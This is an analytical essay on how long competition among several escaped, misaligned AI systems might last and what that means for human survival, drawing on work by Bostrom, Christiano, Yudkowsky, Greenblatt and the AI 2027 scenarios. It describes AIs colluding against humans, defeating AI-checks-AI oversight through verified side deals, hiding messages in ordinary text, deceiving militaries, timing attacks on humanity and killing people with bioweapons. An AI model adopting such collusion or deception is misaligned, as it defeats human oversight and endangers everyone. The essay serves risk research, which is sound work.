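# How long competition among rival misaligned AIs would last, and what its length means for human survival

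## What the competitive window is and how it can end

The competitive window is a hypothetical period in which two or more powerful AI systems, none of them under human control, compete over the future because they have different goals. It begins when at least two such systems are powerful enough to contest the outcome, and it ends when they have settled who gets what. The term is a working label, since the period has no established name.

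Most writing about AI takeover describes a single system that outwits humanity. If several systems escape at about the same time, humans may instead live through a struggle between powers much stronger than they are, and their chances of survival could be quite different if it lasts one week rather than fifty years. Few authors have directly addressed how long such a struggle would last. The relevant claims appear mostly in papers on other subjects and in online comment threads, and they are arguments and guesses with almost no measurement behind them.

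### The basic terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with what its developers, and people generally, want. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "control problem" for the task of designing AI systems that do what their developers intend. Developers who fail at that task get a misaligned AI. Bostrom also points out that if the world's AIs are copies of one template, or slight modifications of it, they may all contain the same flaw. This makes it more plausible that several would escape at once. But copies that shared one goal would not compete with each other, so a competitive window opens only if their goals also differ.

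A world is multipolar when it has several independent powers and none can dictate to the rest. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on such worlds, and *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on part of that chapter, describes the multipolar scenario as one "where no single agent takes over the world". That part deals with wages, capital and population growth in an economy with strong property rights, where something like human law still operates. The competitive window is a special and rather harsher case, because the rivals have no court or police above them.

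The opposite of a multipolar world is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including who holds which territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a moral code that everyone follows because doing so benefits them. A textbook definition, in AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?*, is narrower and covers only an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. Two AIs bound by an unbreakable treaty could form a singleton in Bostrom's sense but not in the textbook's. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Under his broader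 definition, that forecast includes negotiated singletons, and it gives no date.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that could produce a singleton by force. A commenter on Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gives Bostrom's definition from the book as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This describes a capacity, which its holder may or may not use. The same commenter suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in its first year with atomic bombs, had it chosen to attack Soviet cities. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third said that a state that saw even odds of world supremacy and destruction would probably hold back, while an AI with no aversion to risk might take the gamble. So whether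 a lead of a given size ends the competition could depend on how much risk its holder will accept.

### How the window opens and closes

The competitive window opens when a second misaligned AI becomes strong enough that the strongest one cannot simply impose its will. If one system gains a decisive strategic advantage before any rival reaches that point, and uses it, the window never opens. When the window does open, humans may still be numerous and may still run farms, armies and governments, but they do not control any of the competing AIs.

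Three kinds of settlement can end the competitive window, and the simplest is victory by one AI. It might, for example, discover how to disable its rival's data centres, seize the chips within a week, and from then on stop anyone from building another system of comparable power. Bostrom notes in the 2005 essay that an agency with a large technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up. Grace's reading group discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a historical model, because each time a few hundred men brought down a state of millions. Objectors replied that the Spanish had help from epidemics, hostages and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, answered that an AI would have help too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. If he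 is right, an AI could win without being stronger by itself than everyone else combined.

A binding agreement ends the competitive window even though the rivals still exist. For example, two AIs could divide the solar system between them, each with inspection devices inside the other's factories that would halt any work on a forbidden weapon. A truce that either side can drop when its position improves leaves the window open, even if the rivals appear to be at peace. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is one way to make an agreement binding. Its followers are required to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have joined, and if they can monitor and enforce compliance, joining is in the self-interest of those still outside.

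In a merger, the rivals replace themselves with a single successor. Suppose one AI wants to fill space with computers that prove theorems and another wants to fill it with a particular kind of crystal. They jointly design a successor that gives each aim a fixed weight, inspect it together, hand over their hardware and shut down. If the successor is what it appears to be, neither rival is left to defect, as either might after an agreement. The main difficulty comes at the handover, when each side has to trust the design.

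Convergence here means the state after any of these settlements, in which the AIs act as one power or under one enforced agreement. A fair test of convergence is whether the arrangement has the two powers Bostrom ascribes to a singleton: it can put down threats to itself, and it decides who holds what. The fighting could also stop because the contenders destroy one another, which would end the contest without settling it. In a 2017 paper, Bostrom raises the related worry that attack may become much easier than defence at some level of technology, in which case a world of many independent powers stays exposed to ruin for as long as it remains divided.

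### What to count, and in what units

The competitive window is the period in which AIs that humans can no longer control compete with one another. It is distinct from the earlier contest between humans and a single AI, whose outcome depends on whether people notice the danger, cut the power or retrain the system in time. One commenter on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argued that the first AI to attempt to wipe out humanity might well lack the means and fail. A failed attempt followed by a human response would belong to that earlier contest.

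The two may overlap in time, for instance if fairly weak AIs begin to fight each other while human armies still have some power. Bostrom compared a world of competing AIs with no strong state over them to seventeenth-century Europe. The AIs correspond to the larger states, and human populations to small principalities that seek safety by joining the winning coalition. The principalities have some influence, but the large states decide the war. Bostrom had doubts about how long such a balance of power would last and how humans would fare under it.

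The length of the window can be measured in calendar time or in the number of moves the AIs can make. For humans the two are closely linked, because people need days to draft an offer and years to develop a weapon. AIs could make many more moves in the same time. Two systems that exchanged one offer and one reply every second would complete 86,400 rounds of bargaining in a day (an illustrative figure, and perhaps a low one). Research might speed up as well. A commenter under Soares's post used a published model of AI progress to estimate that it would take about six months to go from the full automation of AI research to systems near the limits of what ordinary supercomputers could run, with algorithms becoming some hundred million times more efficient on the way. He warned that he did not take this part of the model very seriously. If those gains were spread evenly, efficiency would increase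 tenfold about every 23 days, and a six-month war might run through eight generations of weapons and strategies, each based on AI ten times more efficient than the last.

Physical work is harder to speed up, because ships have to cross oceans and concrete has to set. Human institutions are slow too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force the world to handle large challenges far faster than those institutions can manage. A window of a month might therefore give rival AIs ample time to negotiate, but a parliament only enough time for a first debate. Writers who call the window "short" may mean very different things by it. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* expected multipolar worlds to resolve into unipolar ones after "not much time", and then put that at decades or centuries, which is short compared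 with the future of the galaxy but could outlast a human life.

Rival AIs can also compete without fighting during the window. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a discussion of worlds with very many AIs, describes systems that compete in some sort of equilibrium, "maybe economically, maybe militarily", and calls the case underexplored. Rival AIs might spend years building power plants and chip factories in peace because each is unwilling to start a war it could lose. The great powers of the industrial era are a partial precedent. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* observes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations, but there were always several, and they kept each other in check. It also argues that AI could break this pattern. Peaceful rivalry counts towards the length of the window because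 who gets what is still unsettled. A long window and a long war are therefore separate predictions, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

In his post, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it. The AI could use the energy in living things, and the Earth would freeze if the AI took the sun's output for itself. He added that a humanity that had just built one superintelligence could build another, so even an AI that had already beaten its rivals would have a motive to remove people. Two researchers briefly discussed the length of the window in the comments under the post in 2023.

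Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, but with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. He thought indifference was a less likely cause of death than several others, because sparing humans would take only a tiny share of a powerful AI's resources. He called conflict between powerful AI systems "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover".

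His mechanism works through relative gains. The AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by wrecking the human habitat to develop a few days faster, because the resources of space will still be there next week. But if one AI is at war with an equal, a few days' lead may bring it a much larger share of the total. Each rival therefore has a strong reason to grow at full speed and take what it needs from humans. Christiano saw the same logic in a takeover by weaker systems, which might kill people to carry out threats or to be sure of their own safety.

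Soares replied to this point, "I don't particularly expect drawn-out resource fights", and suspected that the two of them disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one system can easily pull far ahead, any fight over resources ends quickly.

This shows where the two men disagree but does little to settle the question. Neither gave a length in days or years, and each said he had not thought much about the matter. Their positions are also closer than they seem. Christiano did not forecast a long war, and his argument depends only on there being a period in which a few days make a difference. A contest that Soares would call short could include such a period. The danger Christiano describes would disappear entirely only if the leading AI gained its advantage so early, and recognized it so clearly, that it never had reason to hurry.

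Others in the thread questioned whether there were only two possibilities. One commenter objected to the phrase "the AI" because it implied a single system in charge. Another replied that several AIs could agree to split the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations, as long as their preferences were not diametrically opposed. The commenter who had offered the six-month estimate thought several competing groups plausible, though he put the chance at no more than 80%. He expected them to cooperate in disempowering humans, as colonial powers had overrun other peoples while fighting one another, and imagined that their own conflict would end in a negotiated peace. A debate about decisive advantage alone would miss this outcome, in which the AIs compete but none wins outright.

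The length of the window therefore depends on more than the point Soares singled out. Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, affects whether a small head start becomes an overwhelming one. AI Safety Book lists a fast takeoff among the factors that favour a single dominant AI. Rivals that communicate well and can verify each other's claims could trust a treaty or a merger sooner. Bostrom expected reliable lie detection to help a singleton form, and cryptography to hinder some kinds of singleton. Even rivals that understand each other perfectly may fail to agree on a deal that benefits everyone if one side cannot bind itself to keep it. The number of rivals also matters, because global coordination may be easier, as Bostrom suggests, when fewer actors hold advanced AI at the start.

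## The case that the window closes almost at once

People expect a very short competitive window for two reasons. Some think one AI will pull so far ahead that its rivals can never challenge it. Others expect the rivals to be fairly well matched, but able to foresee how a fight would end and to divide the gains without fighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made both arguments. They are harder to answer together than separately, because a critic who shows that the leading AI would have only a small advantage also shows that the AIs would have a reason to make a deal.

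### A leader that nobody can catch

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* summarizes the runaway scenario that people associate with Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. In this scenario, an AI improves itself, becomes vastly more intelligent than every other AI, and ends up with all the power in the universe. The essay calls this "AI monotheism".

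Self-improvement can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. Suppose one laboratory is a month ahead of another. If AI takes five years to go from human ability to far beyond it, the follower stays about a month behind and can probably still defend itself. If it takes a week, the leader finishes about three weeks before the follower starts. Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that two independent projects are unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasts only days or weeks.

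The leader still has to use those three weeks to stop its rivals, and intelligence alone does not disable an AI in another data centre. The argument therefore has to explain how the leader turns intelligence into force. A commenter discussing Yudkowsky's work suggested a new technology. He imagined many AIs with goals such as maximizing paperclips, all behaving well in an economy where humans enforce the law, because none of them could win a fight against humanity. Then one AI discovers a technology, perhaps machines that build things molecule by molecule, that can reliably kill all humans and destroy every rival AI. He predicted that the AI would use it, however well it had behaved until then.

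The AI in this story need not have suddenly become smarter. As the commenter pointed out, humans developed nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge, not because their brains had recently improved. So the runaway argument depends less on a very fast takeoff than it first appears to. But it assumes that such a technology exists and that one AI would find it well before the others found the same thing or a defence. If all this is right, the AIs never have a period of competition, and humans remain in charge until they die along with the other AIs.

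In a written exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, Yudkowsky treated it as certain that a sufficiently capable system can climb to superintelligence. Tallinn took him to be uncertain about how abruptly the climb would begin, but to see no reason to rule out a very abrupt start. Soares's doubt that AIs would have long fights over resources relies on this uncertain point, since a gradual climb would give rivals time to follow.

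A world that starts with several powers could also fall to one of them later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a singleton might form after a multipolar transition to machine intelligence if a second technological transition were steep enough to give one of the surviving powers a decisive strategic advantage. A singleton might also form through a treaty, which could spare everyone wars and arms races if the parties could agree on terms and enforce them. These possibilities support the view that competition ends more strongly than the view that it ends quickly, because a second transition might come decades after the first.

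### Rivals that would rather divide than fight

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he argued that superintelligences would make a deal with each other that humans could not join, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals, he thought the natural equilibrium was one in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

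Point 35 is about plans to play AIs off against each other, for example by having one AI check another's designs. Yudkowsky expected these plans to fail once the AIs could reason about each other's code. If the designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips, the designer can commit to sharing the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. The checker has good reason to accept if it can verify the commitment. The designer wouldn't make this offer to a human checker, who couldn't verify it.

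Rival AIs might share resources to avoid the losses of war. Suppose, for illustration, that two AIs could fight over all the resources within reach, that the stronger would have a 70% chance of winning, and that the war would destroy a tenth of the resources. By fighting, the stronger could expect 63% of the original total and the weaker 27%. Any division that gives the stronger more than 63% and less than 73%, known as the bargaining range, would leave both better off than war. If both AIs can work this out and trust the deal to hold, they might need only seconds to see that dividing the resources is better for both.

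An AI that wants to make as many pencils as possible should prefer a guaranteed 30% of the universe to a gamble with an expected share of 27%. Some writers have objected that a pencil maximizer and a paperclip maximizer could not compromise, because only one of them can fill the universe with its product. That objection holds only for an AI that sees no value in getting less than the whole universe.

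In a later debate on Twitter, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, asked for the strongest arguments against a balance of power between AI systems that keeps the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences could make "logical handshakes", agreements they reach by reasoning about each other's thinking, or could jointly build systems they all trust. They would therefore "form a natural coalition that excludes mammals". D'Angelo replied that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works.

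Yudkowsky replied that lawyers combined cannot casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo doubted that they would want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed about many lawyers, but said that nobody has solved the problem of building an AI with that kind of restraint. I think D'Angelo's comparison somewhat weakens the idea that easy communication is enough for a coalition to destroy outsiders. The coalition must also have overwhelming power over them and no reason to spare them, and Yudkowsky assumes both for misaligned superintelligences.

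Another reader asked whether point 34 assumed a fast takeoff. If AIs developed slowly under human laws and customs, they might still cooperate through those institutions once they became superintelligent, and humans could remain part of the arrangement. The commenter with the story about the new technology thought this would make no difference, because AIs that had spent eight years in a human legal system could negotiate a new one to take effect once the humans were dead. That answer assumes the AIs could easily change the rules, but the reader pointed out that common law is hard to change even when individuals would prefer something else.

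The argument is also only about superintelligences. In the discussion around the essay, one participant accepted that fairly weak AIs, trained by present methods, might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. That is a fair question for someone with a safety plan, but the concession matters for the length of the window because the first AIs to escape human control may be the weak kind.

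### Ruthenis's argument from frequent contact

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, has argued that rival AIs would ally even without logical handshakes. He was answering people who hope to use several misaligned AIs as checks on each other. They reason that the AIs' goals probably conflict with each other as well as with ours, so humans might be able to create situations where each AI gains by betraying the rest and siding with us.

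Ruthenis found the usual replies to this plausible. Good reasoners may converge on the same methods, so that each superintelligence can predict the others by examining its own thinking, and all of them can join a conspiracy without communicating. They might also inspect each other's code and plan a joint successor, or hide messages in ordinary-looking text. He suspected that something like this would happen, but he did not think an alliance required it.

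The argument requires only that powerful systems can negotiate with each other faster than they negotiate with weaker ones. Suppose humans offer one of two AIs a reward for betraying the other, and the AI promises to answer in a week. During that week it holds thousands of exchanges with its rival about much larger matters, and it hints at the humans' offer to win a concession on one of them. The rival becomes suspicious and prepares for a betrayal, which reduces what the first AI would gain from it. The rival then makes a better offer of its own. When the humans return, the first AI no longer has any reason to help them. Neither AI feels loyalty to the other, but each has had far more chances than the humans to protect its interests. Ruthenis told the story with two colonial powers and a native tribe in place of the AIs and the humans.

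Frequent talks help two rivals find common ground against a third party, which is a good reason to distrust plans that rely on AIs betraying each other. But talks can also go on for a very long time without producing a final division, so they are much weaker evidence about how soon the AIs would settle things among themselves.

### An alliance against humans is not a settlement

Two AIs may agree not to warn humans about each other without settling who gets the asteroids or what happens if one of them later doubles its computing power. So the competitive window could stay open for years even if they allied within hours of first contact.

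The people who predict such alliances have often described them this way. Yudkowsky told D'Angelo that there would be "a balance of power among them, but not with us in it", which leaves the window open. The commenter on point 34 considered a technology that could kill all humans but not destroy rival AIs. He expected its discoverer to kill the humans and then carry on collaborating or competing with the other AIs. Ruthenis thought that superintelligences could not hand their resources to a joint successor while humans were still around, but that the prospect of doing so later made it worthwhile to conspire now. He admitted that building the successor might be hard, because each AI could try to sabotage the design in its own favour.

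The claim that AIs would quickly cooperate against humanity is better supported than the claim that they would quickly stop being rivals, but only the second claim is about how long the window lasts.

### The treaty in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) worked through both steps in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario they offered as their best guess about the near future. A leading American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. When evidence appears that OpenBrain's best AI is working against its makers, the story splits into two endings. In both, American and Chinese AIs strike a deal and enforce it through a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. The American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned only in the "race" ending, where OpenBrain presses on.

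In that ending, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in November 2027, and December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, is mildly superhuman by early 2028. It recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then persuades its country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over factories and arms to their AIs.

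Humans believe the 2029 treaty ends an arms race and replaces both AIs with a successor that wants America and China to flourish. The successor, Consensus-1, actually pursues a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival once it is running. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, so in this story humans survive the period of competition and die after the AIs converge.

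The window opens in early 2028 and closes during 2029, so it lasts roughly one to two years. The AIs never fight. They spend the time accumulating robots and factories and winning over human governments. That is a long time for the AIs. In the scenario, Agent-5 thinks at about 200 times human speed, so a century passes inside its collective in the first half of 2028 alone. By that measure, the rivals take centuries to complete their settlement.

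In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds an AI called Safer-4 that obeys its makers. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits to being misaligned. They agree on a split by something like a game-theoretic calculation, and Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger. DeepCent-2 also offers to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of the resources. Humans still control Safer-4, so this is not strictly a case of competition among misaligned AIs. Still, the bargaining in the scenario is quick, while replacing the chips takes several months, and in October the new chips are still a minority of the total.

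The deal depends on some strong assumptions about verification. It assumes that the AIs already know how to give a superintelligence whatever goals they choose, so they can build one that is loyal to a treaty. Both sides can monitor the replacement of the old AIs, and factories can produce chips that run only treaty-compliant AIs and reveal tampering. The two sides then swap their chips in step, so that neither gains an advantage by pulling out halfway.

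If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the treaty-bound 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. Either side could hide a data centre full of old chips, but the new AIs would be bound to hunt it down, even on their own side, so the inspectors don't have to find every chip. This is an ingenious answer to cheating late in the process, but it protects the parties much less at the beginning, when AIs that no treaty binds still hold almost all the power. The authors call the replacement step tricky.

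Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than they described, and they compared writing the later chapters to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, about a year later than in the scenario. The intervals between events matter more here than the dates, but the intervals are also guesses.

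### What has to be true for each argument

A runaway victory requires a large gap in power, but the winner does not have to trust its rivals, communicate with them, or even know what they want. A quick bargain requires rivals that are strong enough to inflict serious losses on each other, that roughly agree on who would win, and that can make binding commitments before the balance of power shifts. An AI that expects to be invincible next month has little reason to settle for a 60% share today, and a rival that sees this has a reason to attack at once.

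The two arguments therefore don't cover a leader that is too weak to win safely but still growing too fast for anyone to trust its promises. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) treats catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk in its own right, one that remains even if developers align those systems.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027* with more competitors, puts its AIs in roughly this position. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-1 (later Deep-2), join forces in October 2027 by mixing hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single organization. Each would do best to cooperate while that helps and then betray the other once it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so the alliance holds. In December they offer a deal to Elara-3, an aligned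 American AI that is improving quickly and could soon overwhelm them. The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and the other two a quarter each.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 then have to keep the balance of power from shifting while they build an enforcer, their own version of Consensus-1. They estimate that making enough chips for it will take nearly a year. In the meantime, the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a stronger AI. The treaty could break down at any time, and both AIs are ready to resume trying to take over if it does. The AI Futures Project considered both outcomes plausible and followed the one where the treaty holds, in large part because it was easier to model.

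Commenting on the scenario, Kokotajlo said the upheaval followed by a grand treaty felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won outright, or a third world war might have broken out. The scenario's main author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems. He did not know whether this was due to a lack of imagination, since he had taken the idea from *AI 2027*, or to "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

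## The case that competition lasts long enough to endanger humans

Even if rival AIs took only a year to reach a settlement, which would be quick by the standards of human diplomacy, people could be badly harmed in that time. Several writers expect the AIs to settle eventually but think humans could die first. Some think this could happen through an industrial race that wrecks the Earth as a side effect. Others think an AI that fears its rivals would attack early, before it could be confident of winning.

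### What a few days are worth to a rival

Christiano's argument against Soares depends on how little an AI without rivals would lose by waiting. He thought that industry growing at full speed was a more plausible danger to the human habitat than an AI taking the sun's output. An AI without rivals could keep the Earth livable by expanding industry more slowly, which he guessed would delay it by closer to a month than a year. That is almost nothing to an AI that expects to use the resources of space for billions of years, so even a slight preference for keeping humans alive would be enough to make it wait.

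Now suppose there is a second AI of equal strength, and the two have settled nothing between them. As an illustration, suppose each doubles its factories and weapons every ten days, and they will eventually divide space in proportion to their strength. If one of them waits for two days while the other carries on, its share falls from 50% to about 47%. If it waits for 30 days, its rival becomes eight times as strong and its share falls to 11%. If both wait for 30 days, each still gets half, and they lose almost nothing by the delay.

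This argument depends on the AIs not having settled how to divide space. If two AIs already have a reliable agreement to take half each, neither loses much by arriving a month late. In a separate discussion with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, Christiano said competition would most obviously do harm through a space race with insecure property rights, or through war between blocs that save at different rates.

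The race must also last long enough for industry to reach a dangerous size. Christiano didn't say how long that would take, but we can make a rough estimate from the heat industry gives off. Human civilization uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Industry that gave off a tenth as much heat as the sun supplies would make the planet far hotter than humans have ever known it. Getting there from today's level takes a little over nine doublings, which means about nine months if industry doubles every month and about nine years if it doubles every year. A contest that ended within a week would probably not kill people with heat, though pollution or weapons could kill them sooner.

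### Greenblatt's uncoordinated race

Ryan Greenblatt stated the conditions more exactly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Like Christiano, he thought that a very small wish to keep humans alive would usually stop an AI from killing them through industrial growth, but he listed exceptions. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would matter a great deal to it, or it might never get round to such a minor goal. Or several AIs might be in a massive industrial race, unable to coordinate, and any one that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources.

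Both parts of that last condition have to hold. AIs that can coordinate can share the burden of sparing humans, and if the burden is small even for an AI acting alone, a slightly kind AI can spare them without anyone's agreement.

Greenblatt's ranking of ways to keep humans alive gives some reason to doubt that saving them would take much of an AI's resources. Preserving the Earth would take the most, keeping people in shelters while the oceans boil would take less, and scanning their brains to run them as software would take less still. An AI in a race couldn't preserve the Earth unless it and its rivals all slowed down, but shelters need only materials and machines. If an AI whose industry doubled every ten days put a thousandth of it into shelters, it would fall behind by about twenty minutes. It might therefore save some people even while the race destroyed everything around them, as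 long as it could defend the shelters against rivals that didn't care.

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a real advantage early on, and that systems that pursued only power could quickly outcompete the rest. He was describing automated companies whose boards let them act with less and less supervision, so his argument applies only loosely to escaped AIs. His point about timing still holds, because at the start of the competitive window people use a large part of the land and energy the AIs are competing for, and an AI with a handful of factories has few resources to spare for humans.

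A single reckless AI may be enough to endanger humans. Greenblatt noted that even if some AIs didn't want rapid growth, it would happen anyway if others did, unless the AIs coordinated or the cautious ones fought to stop it. He also thought that having more rogue AIs would make it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. On the other hand, an AI might kill fewer people because it needed human allies for a while, and rivals at war would need allies more than an AI that had already won. Greenblatt guessed that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, but he didn't estimate how much of that risk comes from races.

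### A shared speed limit

If both AIs in the earlier example wait for a month, neither loses any of its share, so rivals that could trust each other have good reason to agree on a limit to how fast anyone may grow. They would also avoid some risks of hurrying, such as building a successor that doesn't share their goals. The agreement would not have to include everyone. One participant in the discussion with Critch pointed out that the leading powers are few enough to bargain with each other, and could sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller actors. He was talking about governments with AI advisers, but a few dominant AIs could be in a similar position.

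The AI Futures Project's scenario ends with a "speed limit" on AI development, which replaces the treaty's ban on AI research once the enforcer is running. The rivals would be most tempted to race in the months before the enforcer is ready. A limit on industry might be easier to check than a limit on software, because power plants are hard to hide, at least on the Earth's surface.

But AIs that agree to slow down will choose a speed that suits them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, describes how European states divided Africa by negotiating among themselves and imposed borders with little regard for the people who lived there. AIs that cared nothing for humans could agree on a limit that prevented a war between them and still let their industry ruin the climate. For the agreement to protect humans, at least one AI has to value human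 survival enough to ask for a slower pace. Even a slight preference could be enough, because each AI loses very little once they all slow down together.

### Attacking before a better AI arrives

The races above begin with AIs that already hold most of the power. An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about an "AGI battle royale" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) starts earlier, when an AI would still need years to become strong enough to defeat humanity. In those years developers keep releasing new systems, including updated versions of the same AI with slightly different goals. The argument assumes that each AI will settle for nothing less than the whole universe, so every new release threatens the existing AIs. An AI that waits grows stronger but has more rivals to beat.

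A simple model divides an AI's chance of defeating humanity by the number of competing AIs, adjusted for their relative power. The chance starts at 1% and grows by a fixed factor every year until it reaches 100%. The table shows the results for some illustrative growth rates.

| Yearly growth in the AI's chance of defeating humanity | Yearly growth in the number of competing AIs | Best time to attack | Overall chance of winning |
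|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.5 times | After nearly 7 years | About 7% |
| 1.5 times | Doubles | At once | 1% |
| 1.5 times | Doubles, then 1.2 times after sabotage in year 3 | After about 13 years | About 2% |
| 1.5 times | Doubles, then 1.2 times after sabotage in year 6 | At once | 1% |

When a misaligned AI's power grows faster than the competition, it waits until it is sure of defeating humanity, then strikes, because further delay only adds rivals. The surviving AIs fight each other after the humans are dead. When the competition grows faster, the AI's prospects never improve, so it attacks at once, even if its chance of success is one in a million.

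The sabotage in the last two rows slows the arrival of new AIs. An AI could damage AI companies with viruses, or arrange for a rival to carry out an attack that killed a few hundred or a few thousand people and made humans wary of new systems. In the model, sabotage halves the AI's own chance of defeating humanity. It is still worthwhile in year 3, but not by year 6, when there are already too many rivals.

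This rivalry may not be bad for humans, because a series of hopeless attacks would warn people while they could still respond. The writer who proposed the model thought that taking over the world is very hard and that early AGI will be quite dumb, so he expected the competition to grow faster. He found the result fairly reassuring, even though such attacks would kill people. Much of this rivalry would also happen before the competitive window opens, because humans still control most of the power.

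He doubted that the AIs could cooperate for long. In his example, if two AIs both wait, they are sure to defeat humanity, and each then has a 50% chance of winning. If only one attacks the other, its chance rises to 51% and the other's drops to 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Attacking is better for each AI whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

However, an AI gains only one percentage point by betraying a peaceful partner. A slightly larger penalty would keep two peaceful AIs at peace, although an AI that expected an attack would still do better to attack as well. Humans might hope for a betrayal, because under the same numbers there is a 60% chance that neither AI wins when both attack. The AIs might even help humans bring down whichever of them came closest to winning.

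### The advantage of striking first

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes a related argument about AIs that obey different humans, rather than misaligned AIs. It begins with a fairly slow takeoff in which nobody stops others from building AGI, and more and more people control systems that can improve themselves. Any of these people can order an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and keep improving itself until it finds a weapon that works. The AI could do this underground, or far from Earth if necessary. The first to try probably wins, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round.

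The argument assumes that attack is easier than defence, because it is harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise. It also predicts that the worst people would tend to win, because more ethical owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction. Misaligned AIs might lack even that restraint. But they might be better than human owners at making promises that others can check, and reliable promises would remove much of the reason to strike first.

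One commenter objected that the argument undermines itself, because if the first attack is powerful enough to win, the first group with AGI could use that power to stop anyone else from building it. The reply was that this might be possible, but would be so bloody and dangerous that decent people would put it off, leaving it to someone worse. In later edits, the essay concedes that the first groups with AGI would probably try it before the technology spread, even at some risk. It also accepts that humanity could survive for a time if a handful of AIs answered to a few governments, but indefinitely only if the AIs found new ways to coordinate.

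A successful first strike would end the competition, perhaps within days of the attack, and could kill most of humanity. A long standoff would mean that no AI had found a strike worth attempting. The risk of a first strike is therefore no reason to expect a long competition, but it means humans could be in great danger even if the competition were short.

### Bargaining from a losing position

An AI that expects newer systems to overtake it could offer to surrender instead of attacking. Like the pencil maximizer that prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble, it could ask for slightly more than it would expect to gain by fighting. It could also reveal other AIs' plans in return for protection. It needs someone strong enough to keep their side of the deal, and whom it can trust to do so after the surrender, when it can no longer fight.

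In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned AIs bargain with the aligned Elara-3 because they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They offer to leave the Earth alone and get three-quarters of space between them, much more than their odds of winning would justify. Elara-3 agrees because it wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. Against a misaligned opponent with no such concern for human lives, the weaker side would probably get a smaller share, but it would also gain less by threatening people.

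In the scenario, humans come close to catastrophe before the bargaining begins. Agent-4 and Deep-2 need to be dangerous to get a good offer, so they gain influence over armies, work on biological weapons and push countries towards war. An Iranian drone swarm hits a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The two AIs contact Elara-3 only when the United States declines to escalate and their chance of provoking a world war fades.

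## The case that rival AIs stay separate for a long time

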